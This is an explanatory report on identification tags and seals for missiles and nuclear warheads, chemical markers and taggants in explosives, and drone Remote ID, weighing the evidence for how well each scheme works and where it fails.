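| STAR fibre-optic loop | Light leaking at random between nine glass fibres | Connector faults prevented a full test; the Energy Department withdrew it in June 1991 |
| Ultrasonic tag | Echoes from irregularities inside the missile's composite casing | Seldom confused two casings, but too often rejected the right one |
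| Acoustic resonance | Frequencies at which the whole object vibrates | Promising, but repeated readings did not agree closely enough |
| Diode tag | Microwaves returned by a small group of diodes | Changed too much with temperature |
| Label microscopy | Fine surface structure of a printed label | Relied on the inspector's judgement |
| Particle tape | Hematite grains on tape that tears when someone removes it | Less stable in the cold, especially with few grains |
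| Electronic chip | Encrypted identity number | Promising, but needed better data security and a secure way to attach it |
| SLITS loop | Hematite grains in the block that joins the loop's ends | Met all operational requirements |

In principle, the ultrasonic tag had the best protection against transfer, because the casing itself was the tag and there was nothing to peel off. But a small error in placing the scanner changed the echoes, and nobody knew whether the echoes would stay the same for years. Cork and other protective coatings, which cover most of the composite material on American missiles, also blocked the sound. An inspector who relies on a missile's natural features has to accept whatever material the manufacturer used, instead of choosing a stable one as engineers can when they make a tag.

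BDM itself had designed the SLITS loop. The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory tried to open the loop without leaving evidence and had not succeeded when BDM wrote its report. In a June 1991 scoring exercise, the loop came first, another BDM design second, and the particle tag third. Eleven of the twelve experts behind the scores worked for BDM, so the exercise is weak evidence that the loop was better.

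### Reading the tag without touching it

Sandia kept developing the particle tag after the Pentagon's programme ended. Gonzales and colleagues tested new matching software on pictures of 244 tags, making about 1.2 million comparisons. When two pictures showed the same tag under the same light, on average 45 per cent of the features in the new picture matched the reference. For pairs that should not match, the average was 0.02 per cent. Some blurred pictures of the right tag scored only about 3 per cent, but this was still higher than any wrong pair. When the software also required the two pictures to line up almost exactly, it accepted every right pair and no wrong ones. But it could not detect changes to a small area of a tag, so a partly altered tag might pass.

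Merkle and colleagues then built an automated reader and tried it 1,543 times on three tags. It worked in 86 per cent of the trials and verified the tag in every one of those. The failures came from the software around the pattern check. In nearly three-quarters of them, the reader could not recognise the printed label that identified which reference pictures to use.

These readers had to rest on the tag or dock with a frame around it. *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader*, by Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, lists reasons to avoid contact. A weapon's owner may forbid contact or insist on reading the tag while the inspector watches. Equipment that never touches the weapon can also be easier to approve as safe, and a reader without a frame could work on curved surfaces.

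*Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, 2014) describes a handheld reader that works from about 10 centimetres away and reports tests on two tags. Software shows the inspector how to line up the reader, waits until the alignment is good enough, and takes about 100 pictures in roughly a second. Between 8 and 36 per cent of the features matched when the inspector returned to the same tag, while almost none matched between different tags. The pass mark of 5 per cent was arbitrary, and two tags are too few to establish an error rate.

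Nobody can hold a reader perfectly still, so the handheld version has to tolerate an error of about 6 degrees in the tilt of a grain, compared with 1.7 degrees for a docked reader. This makes tags easier to forge. To compensate, Smartt and colleagues used a sharper camera that also records the shapes of the grains. By their "very rough" estimate, this makes the pictures about three times as distinctive. They acknowledge that no formula can express how hard a tag would be for an opponent to copy.

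### What happened when a laboratory attacked 94 seals

Sandia has repeatedly described the particle tag as resistant to copying and removal, but Sandia also invented it. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia, of the Los Alamos team that tested security devices, examined 94 seal designs from companies and the US government, most of them in widespread use. They defeated all 94, getting past each seal without leaving any evidence that its usual inspection would reveal.

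They demonstrated 132 attacks, which took an average of 4.3 minutes and cost an average of $56, including tools. The times ranged from three seconds to about two hours, and the costs from 15 cents to $750. The times are for one practised person and exclude the work of devising the attack. More expensive seals gave almost no extra protection, since each additional dollar in price added less than a second to the average attack.

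In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) tested 198 more seals and again defeated every one quickly with simple methods. High-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many low-tech ones. Small changes to a seal, or to how people used it, would often have helped a great deal, but users almost never made them.

The 94 seals included adhesive tapes, metal cables, bolts and a few fibre-optic and electronic devices. Johnston and Garcia do not list reflective particle tags among the types, so their study does not show that anyone has defeated one. They found that a high price, advanced technology and official use are poor evidence that a seal is secure. The results also matter for any tag that sits inside a sealed box, such as the Buddy Tag.

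### A tag that stands beside the warhead

Even a harmless patch of resin may be unacceptable on a nuclear warhead. Padilla and Valencia's *Arms Control Verification Technologies* lists safety and secrecy among the special difficulties of arms control. Sandia first worked on the Buddy Tag for missiles, and its engineers described a motion sensor for the tag in *Buddy Tag's motion sensing and analysis subsystem* (1991). More than twenty years later, a team from Sandia and Princeton University returned to the idea for warheads, with support from the US State Department.

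In the scheme that DeLand and colleagues describe, each country declares how many warheads it has and receives one tag for each from the other side. It keeps one tag near each warhead, perhaps in a storeroom at the same site. When a warhead moves to another site, a tag has to go with it, but it can be any of the tags. Inspectors therefore cannot use the tags to track a particular warhead.

When the inspecting country announces a visit, the chosen site stops or severely restricts traffic. The staff switch on the tags, whose sensors then record any movement. Inspectors arrive a day or two later, check that the tags are genuine and unmoved, and count them. They then count the warheads by eye, without touching them, and the two counts should match.

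Suppose a country has declared 100 warheads and received 100 tags, but owns 102 warheads. Inspectors announce a visit to a depot that has 12 warheads and only 10 tags. If the commander sends for two more tags, their sensors should reveal that they were moved. If he doesn't, the inspectors will find 12 warheads and 10 tags, which violates the rule that every warhead must have a tag nearby. This violation does not prove that the country owns more warheads than it declared, since the two missing tags could be in another depot.

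The country cannot hide the shortage by rearranging the tags between visits, because it will always be two tags short somewhere. If the shortage is at one of ten depots and inspectors choose a depot at random each time, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it on one visit and about a 52 per cent chance over seven. As with tagged missiles, these visits would not detect extra warheads at a secret site.

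The reflective particle tag is permanently glued to one missile. The Buddy Tag is not permanently attached, and its motion sensor only has to show that the tag stayed in one place for a day or two. This makes it much less intrusive, but inspectors depend on the sensor being accurate and on somebody watching the gates.

### The prototype and its reviewers

Glaser, DeLand and colleagues (2016), in *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, pictured the tag as a box about 15 centimetres in size, with indicator lights and its own identifier. They planned to use a reflective particle tag as the identifier so that the owner could not make extra Buddy Tags.

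The working prototype used a Raspberry Pi 3 (a cheap single-board computer) and a commercial motion sensor that measures acceleration, rotation and tilt. US arms export rules did not cover the sensor, which made it easier to develop and test a device for use abroad. The prototype ran on batteries for just over 24 hours. A yellow light meant the tag had not moved but had not yet been on for the required time. The light turned green once that time had passed and red if the tag detected a forbidden movement.

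The team required the tag to report any move of more than a metre and to ignore moves of less than 75 centimetres. They chose these distances arbitrarily, to have a target for development. The sensor measures acceleration, so one way to find the distance is to add up the acceleration over time to get speed, then add up the speed in the same way. Small errors grow quickly. If nothing corrected it, a constant error of two millionths of the Earth's gravity, about the smallest step the sensor can register, would look like a metre of movement after little more than five minutes and more than 70 kilometres after a day. The Princeton researchers also tried a statistical method that detects patterns in the signal typical of a real move.

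They tested these methods on short recordings, for example 30 seconds long, in which they shook or moved the device. The tag has to distinguish a slow, careful move from machinery vibration in any building where a warhead might be, without frequent false alarms. DeLand and colleagues say that the prototype needed more testing to show how well it performed. It was also too expensive for a treaty that might need thousands of tags, because the sensor cost several thousand dollars and the aluminium case cost about the same.

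Sandia asked three experts to review the work. Two of them, Sabina Jordan and Tolk, had worked on the earlier tags, Jordan as lead engineer on the original Buddy Tag and Tolk on the particle tag, so this was not an outside assessment. The reviewers called for the sensor to track rotation as well as straight-line movement. They also asked whether a satellite navigation receiver costing less than $20 could replace the sensor. Such a receiver is accurate to about 2.5 metres, which would be enough to show that a tag had not come from a depot many kilometres away. But these receivers work poorly inside bunkers, and a false signal could spoof them.

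Jordan suggested leaving the tags off until an inspection is announced. This would save the batteries and prevent the tags from collecting data between visits, but the owner could move a tag before switching it on. The treaty would therefore need a short deadline for switching the tags on. With a two-hour deadline, a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could bring tags from a depot 120 kilometres away before their sensors started.

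### Fake warheads, open gates and foreign electronics

The motion sensor shows whether a tag has moved, but not whether a warhead has. The commander in the example could hide the violation by driving two warheads out of the depot before the inspectors arrived. Catching him would take satellites or monitors at the gates, and the project did not study how that would work. Warheads are much smaller than the missiles Sandia first designed the tag for, so they are easier to smuggle out and can fit into many more buildings. A site might have to stop most of its work during the notice period.

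If a warhead and its tag are on the road when the inspection is announced, the tag will also show movement on arrival, even though nobody has cheated. DeLand and colleagues suggested keeping these warheads and tags apart from the others until inspectors have examined them, but had not worked out how often this would happen or how much doubt it would cause.

Critics have repeatedly objected that the owner could display fake warheads beside the tags and hide the real ones elsewhere. Inspectors allowed to look only from a distance would probably not notice. DeLand and colleagues reply that the hidden warheads would then have no tags, so finding one anywhere would expose the violation. This deters cheating only if inspectors might visit the hiding place. Sealing the warhead containers or measuring a random sample of warheads would help, but either would bring back some of the intrusion the Buddy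 Tag was meant to avoid. R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) reports that Sandia researchers have developed a new method of verifying warhead attributes.

Another criticism is that declaring the number of warheads at each site might work just as well. But, as with missiles, inspectors can't learn the national total from a correct count at one depot. If the depot's 12 warheads all have genuine tags, however, inspectors know that those 12 fit within the limit. DeLand and colleagues add that tags might work without declarations, for countries unwilling to say where their warheads are. Perry and Zhukov's warhead passports, by contrast, require a record for every warhead.

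Both sides also have reasons to distrust the device. The owner has to keep a computer supplied by a rival near its nuclear weapons. DeLand and colleagues assumed that the tags would not communicate remotely, but the owner will want proof that the device contains no hidden transmitter or recorder. The inspecting side will worry that somebody could alter the sensor or the lights during the years the tag spends in the owner's hands. Letting the owner take apart a random half of the tags, as Fetter and Garwin proposed for missile tags, would help it find hidden hardware, but a subtle change in software is harder to find. DeLand and colleagues left the procedures for building this trust outside their project.

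The prototype's metal case relied on seals and on scans that could detect a hole in the metal. The team suggested that a later version could monitor its own walls and permanently mark itself as compromised if anyone broke in. The reviewers warned that the Buddy Tag depends completely on its tamper protection and its unique identifier. As of 2017, nobody had analyzed the design for vulnerabilities, and the team listed that analysis as the last of its next steps, after a practice inspection with several tags.

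## Chemical markers in plastic explosives

International law has required plastic explosives to contain a chemical tag since 1998, when the 1991 Montreal convention came into force. Manufacturers mix in the chemical so that dogs and vapour detectors can find the explosive. By contrast, no arms treaty adopted Sandia's particle tag or its Buddy Tag.

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The bombers had hidden Semtex, a plastic explosive from Czechoslovakia, in a radio cassette player. British police found about 48 kilograms of Semtex in a London flat the same day, according to Piera Valdés's (2025) *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee*, a legal review for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency. Less than a year after Lockerbie,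 a similar bomb in checked luggage destroyed UTA Flight 772 over the Sahara.

### Why plastic explosives were hard to detect

Plastic explosives are waterproof, stable, safe to handle and easy to mould by hand. These properties make them useful to armies and construction firms, but also let a bomber fit them inside a book, a toy or a small appliance.

Plastic explosives also give off very little vapour for a dog or a machine to detect in a suitcase. ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991) covers mouldable explosives whose main ingredient, when pure, has a vapour pressure below 10⁻⁴ pascals at 25°C. Atmospheric pressure is about 100,000 pascals, so even in a closed box the ingredient would make up less than a billionth of the air.

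A detection marker evaporates much more readily than the explosive. The convention now allows three markers. The manufacturer must spread the marker evenly so that any piece cut from a block contains it. In 2005 an amendment raised the minimum amount of one marker, DMNB, from 0.1 to 1 per cent by weight.

Like the smell in household gas, the marker does not identify the maker or owner. Counterfeiting, a constant worry with missile tags, hardly matters here because a bomber gains nothing from a false marker. But a detector may miss unmarked explosives, so the convention has to get rid of them as well as mark new explosives.

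Detectors can also flag innocent people. When Switzerland tried detection markers in another kind of explosive, its detectors flagged explosives workers and people taking heart medicine, but no criminals.

### Duties, deadlines and exemptions

Britain and Czechoslovakia proposed the treaty, and a conference in Montreal adopted it a little over two years after Lockerbie. No other ICAO treaty has been adopted so quickly. It did not come into force until June 1998 because it first needed 35 ratifications, including at least five from countries that make plastic explosives.

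Each party must prevent anyone from making unmarked plastic explosives on its territory or moving them across its borders, though its military and police may still move old stocks. Civilian holders have three years to use up, destroy, mark or disable their stocks, and the military and police have 15 years.

Explosives already built into shells, mines, missiles and other military devices are exempt from the 15-year limit and may stay unmarked indefinitely. A producer country could also keep putting unmarked explosives into such devices for its first three years as a party. Laboratories and trainers may keep small amounts of unmarked explosives for research, forensic work and detection training.

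These periods start when the convention takes effect for each country. For the first parties, the military deadline passed in June 2013. Iran joined on 30 June 2026, according to ICAO's *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities* (2026). The convention took effect there 60 days later, so Iran's armed forces have until August 2041 to deal with their loose stocks.

The convention had 143 parties in April 2010, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (2010). It had 156 in September 2025, and Iran's accession should bring the total to 157, compared with ICAO's 193 member states.

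No outside body checks whether these countries comply. ICAO cannot inspect factories, monitor stocks or confirm that a government has destroyed them. Piera Valdés contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an international organisation inspects sites.

### Particles that survive the explosion

An identification taggant is a coded particle that investigators can recover after a bomb explodes. The best-known type, which the American company 3M developed and Microtrace now makes, resembles a tiny chip of paint. The order of its coloured layers forms the code. One layer responds to a magnet and another glows under ultraviolet light, which helps investigators find the particles in rubble.

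The code identifies a manufacturer and a batch or period of production. Police can then use the manufacturer's and dealers' sales records to list the last legal buyers. A detection marker, by contrast, is useful only before the explosion and needs no sales records.

In the late 1970s the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) paid the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation, to run a pilot programme. Four manufacturers added the 3M particles to 6.4 million pounds (about 2,900 tonnes) of packaged explosives, according to the National Academies Press' *History of Taggant Research and Use*. Miners and blasters used the explosives in their ordinary work. The programme tested how well companies could add the particles and keep records, and how well investigators could recover and read the particles.

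The Senate was then considering whether to make taggants compulsory, and it asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, to assess them. *Taggants in Explosives* (1980) concluded that the particles survived typical bombings and that investigators could usually recover them. The office expected taggants to be quite useful against some bombers but doubted their value against the most sophisticated terrorists and professional criminals. Leaving out gunpowder would greatly limit the programme, because many pipe bombs contained it. Including the cheap blasting agents used in bulk at mines and quarries would make it about ten times as expensive. Congress decided against a requirement and stopped paying for ATF's research.

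Interest in identification taggants returned after a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995. ATF set up a new study group a year later, according to its *Progress Report*. The National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) recommended that the government not require the taggants for the time being, because the likely benefits did not justify the cost.

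### The case against taggants

Anything added to an explosive can make it less stable. In the pilot programme's tests, the 3M particle caused no problems in dynamite and several other products, but laboratories found it incompatible with one smokeless powder and with a mixture containing TNT. Critics objected that these tests used far more taggant than any product would contain. The National Research Council replied that such tests are standard, partly because they speed up reactions that might otherwise appear only after years in storage.

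In 1979 an explosion at an Arkansas plant that made TNT-based charges led to a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs blamed taggants. The parties settled out of court, and the Council could not establish whether the plant had contained any taggants. The accident is therefore poor evidence against them, but the laboratory results justified keeping them out of TNT products until more tests were done.

The relative cost of tagging depends mainly on the price of the explosive. The fine particles used in the American study cost $326 a pound. At the recommended concentration of one pound of taggant per ton, they added about 16 cents to the cost of each pound of explosive. That would raise the price of premium dynamite, at $1.50 a pound, by 11 per cent and more than double the price of a common blasting agent that sold for 15 cents a pound.

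American companies made about 5 billion pounds of explosives in 1995, so tagging them all at this price would have cost roughly $800 million a year. Tagging only the more sensitive packaged explosives, which made up less than 5 per cent of production, would have cost at most about $40 million. These figures exclude the cost of processing and record keeping, but also the discounts that Microtrace said a large programme would bring.

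Particles that can survive a bomb can also survive ordinary blasting. If a quarry used tagged explosives to extract gypsum, some particles might end up in wallboard, and investigators might find them in the rubble of a bombed building and follow the wrong code. Makers of ceramics, glass and computer chips feared that the particles would contaminate their raw materials. The Council had no tests to show how serious either problem would be, but it expected less contamination from packaged explosives than from bulk products, which were used in far larger quantities.

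The most basic objection to tagging explosives is that many bombers use untagged substitutes. Between 1991 and 1995, commercial high explosives were the main charge in only a small percentage of American bombings. The Oklahoma City bombers used ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser. Tagging fertiliser would mean marking a cheap product that farmers use in enormous quantities.

### Investigative leads and deterrence

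Supporters argued that even a short list of buyers would help police, and that particles on a suspect's clothes or car could link him to a bombing. But investigators could already often identify a product from its chemical residue. American manufacturers also had to print the date and shift of production on packaged high explosives, and these markings helped ATF trace explosives 240 times in 1995. Taggants would help most when the blast had destroyed the packaging and left no useful residue.

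A trace also ends with the last legal buyer, who may not be the bomber. ATF found that about 52 per cent of explosives thefts between 1978 and 1995 took place at users' premises. After such a theft, the code would lead police to the victim of the theft, which could still help by showing roughly where and when the thief had been. For gunpowder, the records stopped even earlier. *Identification*, a National Academies Press study of taggants in gunpowder, explains that nobody recorded which customer received a canister after it left the company that packed it. Taggants alone would therefore have identified the product but not the buyer.

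The McFillen case of 1981 is the one well-known American prosecution involving taggants. Investigators recovered particles and the court convicted McFillen, but people still disagreed in 1998 about how much the particles had contributed.

The argument for deterrence is that bombers who know about taggants will expect the police to catch them. The Council thought this reasonable but knew of no evidence for it. The argument is least convincing for bombers who claim responsibility or expect to die. British officials told the Council that they generally knew the Irish Republican Army was behind the major bombings in their country, so a code would have added little.

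### What the Swiss record supports

Switzerland has required identification taggants in commercial explosives since 1980. The rule exempts military explosives and gunpowder for shooting. Other rules introduced with it required buyers to pass an examination and obtain a licence, owners to lock up their explosives, and sellers to keep records for five years. The number of retailers fell from 200 or more to fewer than 50.

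At first, every batch of each type of explosive had its own code. Manufacturers could not manage this and sometimes put two different codes in one product. After two years the authorities dropped the requirement and let each manufacturer use one code for everything it made, changing it about every six months. Police who read a code therefore have to search half a year of a company's sales. Tagging raised prices by about 10 per cent.

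A specialist laboratory in Zurich looks for the particles with magnets and microscopes. If it finds fewer than ten, it concludes that the bomber used an untagged explosive. The National Research Council obtained these figures for 1984 to 1994, covering both bombings and burglaries in which thieves blew open safes:

| | Cases | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taggants found | 63 | 28 | 44% |
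| No taggants found | 191 | 31 | 16% |

The solved cases add up to 59, but the Council gives a total of 54, so at least one figure is wrong. The error is too small to explain the gap. Even if all five missing cases came from the group with taggants, police would have solved 37 per cent of that group. If the total of 54 is correct, 31 of the solved cases were safe-breakings, so fewer than half involved the kind of bombs that taggants are meant to discourage.

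Chance probably does not explain such a large gap, but taggants may not be the cause either. Tagged explosives came from licensed sellers, who kept records, and from locked stores, whose owners might report a theft. The other cases included fireworks, gunpowder and home-made mixtures, which are harder to trace for reasons unrelated to taggants. Even if taggants explain the whole gap, police would have solved about 10 of the 63 cases without them, instead of 28. Taggants therefore helped to solve at most about 18 extra cases in a decade, or fewer than two a year.

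Untagged explosives also remained common long after the rule took effect. From 1989 to 1994, the Swiss recorded 21 uses of untagged dynamite and 10 of tagged dynamite in bombings. Some of the untagged dynamite may have been old or foreign, and in other cases the laboratory may have missed the particles. The laboratory treats a failed search as proof that there were no taggants, so its records can't show how often taggants fail.

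Bombings in Switzerland became less frequent over these decades, but the Council attributed this mainly to political changes in Europe and only partly to Swiss controls, including licences and locked storage. The Swiss record is good evidence that a small industry can use taggants safely and that taggants help police link related crimes and trace stolen explosives. It is not good evidence that taggants prevent bombings, and it does not show that the scheme would work in the United States, which used about 500 times as much explosive and, unlike Switzerland, has a large mining industry.

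Other European governments considered copying the Swiss. In 2006, British police said they had stopped a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives disguised as drinks. The European Union's justice commissioner then wanted to discuss taggants at a conference on the threat, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss explosives tracing attracts EU interest*. Taggants in factory-made explosives would not have helped police trace a home-made liquid. EU rules adopted in 2008 instead require a unique mark on civil explosive items and records at every stage of the supply chain, according to *Identification and Traceability of Explosives*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE. These marks can identify stolen or unexploded material, but an explosion may destroy them.

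### Judging the convention's effect

There are not even figures like the Swiss ones for the Montreal convention. Piera Valdés credits it with substantially reducing stocks of unmarked explosives and notes that most producer countries have joined. But the reduction is inferred from what the treaty requires, since ICAO does not verify compliance. The convention's technical commission proposed a survey of how well countries were implementing the treaty and how well their equipment detected unmarked explosives, but the answers were too poor to support any conclusion. ICAO's governing council then declined to pay for an independent study.

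Piera Valdés also suspects that many countries never passed the necessary national laws. The latest figures date from 2000, when only 50 countries had passed laws to carry out ICAO's aviation security treaties in general. These figures are too old to show how countries apply this convention today, because it had then been in force for only two years and many of its current parties had not yet joined.

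A fall in attacks with plastic explosives would not prove that markers work, because governments tightened airport security in many ways after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and today's detection equipment relies only partly on markers. British defence scientists predicted in 1997 that better detectors would make markers less relevant. If a scanner can find an unmarked explosive, a marker helps mainly at checkpoints with older equipment or when the scanner misses the explosive.

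Terrorists have also turned to improvised explosives, which contain no marker. The convention may have helped to make plastic explosives harder to use, or bombers may have changed their methods for other reasons. British officials took the Irish Republican Army's use of home-made explosives as a sign that controls on commercial ones were working, but the group still built very large bombs.

The plastic explosives that police seize would give more direct evidence. If the convention works, the share without markers should fall as old stocks run out, although explosives taken from old shells and mines could keep it from reaching zero.

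Some countries wanted the convention to cover other explosives from the start. The United States, the Soviet Union and others objected in 1991 that the research had dealt only with plastic explosives and that a wider treaty would take longer. The technical commission's experts can propose changes to the list of markers but have proposed none since 2005. Extending the treaty to other explosives would probably require a new round of negotiations. ICAO's *Provisional Agenda of the 40th Session of the Legal Committee* listed the commission's future as an item for October 2026.

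## Broadcast identity for drones

A drone in the United States has to broadcast its identity and position throughout its flight, along with the position of its operator or its takeoff point. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, calls this system Remote ID and compares it to a digital number plate. The markers in plastic explosives, by contrast, carry no information about the owner.

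The operator's position matters because a drone, unlike a car, has no driver inside. FAA officials said finding the operator is one of the biggest challenges police face at a drone incident, according to *Drones* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

The final rule, the FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), gives operators three ways to comply. They can fly a drone with built-in Remote ID, attach a broadcast module to a drone that lacks it, or fly without broadcasting inside an area the FAA has approved for this purpose. Model aircraft clubs and schools can apply for such areas. People who build their own drones don't have to include Remote ID, but they must then use a module or fly in one of these areas.

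The rule covers drones that are registered or must be registered, according to the government's online text (eCFR, *Operating Requirement*). Owners do not have to register a drone of up to 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams) if they fly it only for recreation, so the rule does not cover most small toys.

### What the message contains

A drone must send at least one message a second from take-off to shutdown. The table lists the message contents and accuracy limits for both kinds of equipment. The limits come from the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations, and each must hold with 95 per cent probability.

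| Field | Built-in Remote ID | Add-on module | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Drone's serial number or a session ID | Module's serial number | – |
| Drone's latitude and longitude | Yes | Yes | 100 feet (30 m) |
| Drone's altitude | Yes | Yes | 150 feet (46 m) |
| Drone's velocity | Yes | Yes | None given |
| Position on the ground | Operator's | Take-off point | 100 feet (30 m) |
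| Altitude of that position | Yes | Yes | 15 feet (4.6 m) for the operator, 150 feet (46 m) for the take-off point |
| Time of the position reading | Yes | Yes | None given |
| Emergency status | Yes | No | – |

The manufacturer assigns the serial number. A session ID is a substitute identifier that keeps the serial number out of the broadcast, but in 2024 GAO described it as an option operators might have in the future. The time mark lets investigators reconstruct a flight from recorded messages.

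The FAA expected most drones with built-in Remote ID to take the operator's position from a phone paired with the controller. A separate Remote ID module may have no connection to the controller, so it broadcasts the take-off location for the whole flight. If the operator walks away after take-off, the broadcast will lead police to the wrong spot. The error should usually be small, because anyone using a module must keep the drone in sight.

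A technical standard, ASTM F3586-22, sets out how manufacturers can meet these requirements and test for compliance. It uses Bluetooth Long Range and Wi-Fi Beacon, according to iTeh Standards, so an ordinary phone with a suitable app can pick up the messages.

The European Union's drone regulation, 2019/945, requires a similar message that also includes the operator's registration number. European countries generally register the operator instead of each drone, so one number covers all the drones a person flies. The European message also gives the drone's height above the ground or above its take-off point. American drones do not broadcast a registration number, so anyone who wants the owner's name has to start from the serial number.

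### Who can find the owner

Anyone within radio range can read the message, but only the FAA and authorised government and police staff may match the serial number to the owner's name. For most small drones, the public part of the register lists only the owner's town, postal code and number of drones.

The FAA originally wanted drones to send the same information over the internet to service companies, but it dropped that requirement because of unforeseen practical difficulties. It also chose unlicensed radio frequencies so that ordinary phones could receive the signal, even though this shortened its range. Police therefore need a receiver near the drone, and if nobody records the message, there may be nothing to look up afterwards.

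The broadcast reveals where the operator is standing, even when their name is kept private. Commenters on the draft rule feared that strangers angry about a drone would use the broadcast to confront or rob its pilot. In a survey that the Consumer Technology Association submitted to the FAA, 90 per cent of drone owners were uncomfortable with publicly sharing details such as their location and flight history.

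Tyler Brennan, owner of the drone shop RaceDayQuads, took the privacy objection to court. He argued that Remote ID amounted to constant warrantless surveillance and violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. In July 2022 the D.C. Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this argument because people almost always fly drones in public. *DC Circuit Upholds Drone Remote ID Rule* reports that the three judges were unanimous and also dismissed a claim that the FAA had made the rule arbitrarily.

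According to DroneXL (2022), the court noted two differences between Remote ID and a number plate. The Remote ID signal works only while the drone is in use, which makes it less intrusive, but people can read it even when they cannot see the drone.

Brennan challenged the whole rule rather than a particular police use of it. The court noted that the rule does not provide for storing Remote ID data for officials to search later. But the messages are public, and anyone with enough receivers could record them. A city that did this would have something like Britain's archive of number plate readings, but it would also show where each drone's operator was. The judgment is a weaker precedent for such an archive than for an officer reading one drone's signal during an incident.

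### False identities

Remote ID messages do not have to carry a digital signature. CTIA, a wireless industry association, asked the FAA to consider requiring encryption and an authorisation mechanism for every broadcast. The minimum requirements the FAA adopted include error correction, which repairs accidental damage to a radio message, but nothing that proves who sent it.

Someone can broadcast another drone's serial number or report a drone where there is none. Police who look up a copied serial number will find an innocent owner, as they do with a copied number plate, and a false operator position would send them to the wrong place. Some small drones could also use these broadcasts to avoid one another, and *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) warns that false ones could bring aircraft too close together.

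Signatures would make such forgeries harder, but they lengthen the message and use computing power. *TBRD* (2025) reports that ordinary digital signatures take 1.2 seconds to generate. A drone that took this long to sign each message could not send one every second.

The alternative proposed in *TBRD* takes about 10 milliseconds and adds half as much data. The drone attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key, then releases the key shortly afterwards. Receivers keep the message until the key arrives and then check the code. A forger also learns the key then, but receivers no longer accept new messages that use it. Before the flight, a service company gives observers a value they can use to check that each key belongs to the right drone. The researchers built the system with Android phones and tested its effect on false messages in a simulation of four drones, a much simpler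 setting than a busy city.

A signed position can still be false if the drone's navigation receiver is wrong or its owner has altered the software. *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) proposes checking the claimed position against the strength of the received signal. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. If a drone's reported position is 100 metres from one receiver and 200 metres from an identical one, the nearer receiver should measure four times as much power, however strong the transmitter is. Equal readings would cast doubt on the claim. But buildings and antenna angles disturb the measurements, and a correct position does not prove that the serial number is genuine.

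The binding between the tag and the drone is also weak. The rule requires a design that makes tampering harder, and the FAA suggested anti-tamper stickers as a cheap solution. Stickers are only seals, and nobody can inspect them while the drone is in the air. However, the FAA accepted the industry standard, ASTM F3586-22, only with additions, because hiding certain settings from the user was not enough protection, according to Avionics News' *Remote identification of unmanned aircraft* (2022).

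A separate module is even easier to move to another drone. The FAA accepts some of this looseness between tag and drone for hobbyists, who can register all their drones under one number. Their tag is more useful for tracing the owner than for proving which drone is in the air.

### Geofencing and DJI's change of policy

Remote ID identifies a drone but does not keep it out of closed airspace. A drone with built-in Remote ID must be unable to take off if the broadcast is not working. If the broadcast fails in flight, the drone must alert the operator, who must land as soon as practicable. The Remote ID rule does not require anything on board that would prevent a flight over an airport.

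Geofencing restrains a drone directly. The drone's software compares its satellite position with a map of closed zones and stops it at the boundary (Fortune, 2015). The Chinese company DJI, the world's leading maker of small drones, introduced geofencing voluntarily in 2013 and was extending its system in 2015. Operators with a legitimate reason to enter a zone could ask DJI to unlock it.

On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced these hard limits in the United States with warnings. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would show the FAA's maps and alert operators near restricted areas, but would let them decide whether to fly there. The company had begun the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier.

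DJI defended the decision by pointing out that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and that none had made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. It also gave practical reasons. An operator could get the FAA's automated approval at once but then had to wait for DJI's staff to review a second application, which could delay a police or rescue flight. DJI's policy chief, Adam Welsh, told DroneXL (2025) that about half of American urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so even a roof inspection might need both approvals. DJI's maps also did not always match the FAA's.

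DJI called geofencing an educational tool, not an enforcement tool. That description is hard to reconcile with software that stopped drones at a boundary, whatever its original purpose. Brendan Schulman, the company's former head of policy, argued that substantial evidence showed automatic geofencing had contributed to aviation safety, and he worried most about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes these comments. DJI replied to critics that the European change had produced no evidence of greater risk. Neither side gave figures, and a year without an obvious rise in accidents is weak evidence of safety when serious accidents are rare.

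The timing also made people suspicious. Moore points out in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department took a step towards a possible ban on DJI drones. DJI denied any political motive and said it had postponed the change for months to make sure it worked.

Five days before the change, a DJI drone hit and damaged a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. Critics cited the crash, although the hard limits were still in force at the time. Moore notes that the plane's route appears to have stayed outside the temporary no-fly zones. If so, a geofence based on those zones would not have stopped the drone. The crash is better evidence of a gap in Remote ID. The drone weighed less than 250 grams, and operators can switch off the broadcast on such models. Engadget reported that the drone might not have been transmitting and that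 the FBI had to look for the pilot by other means.

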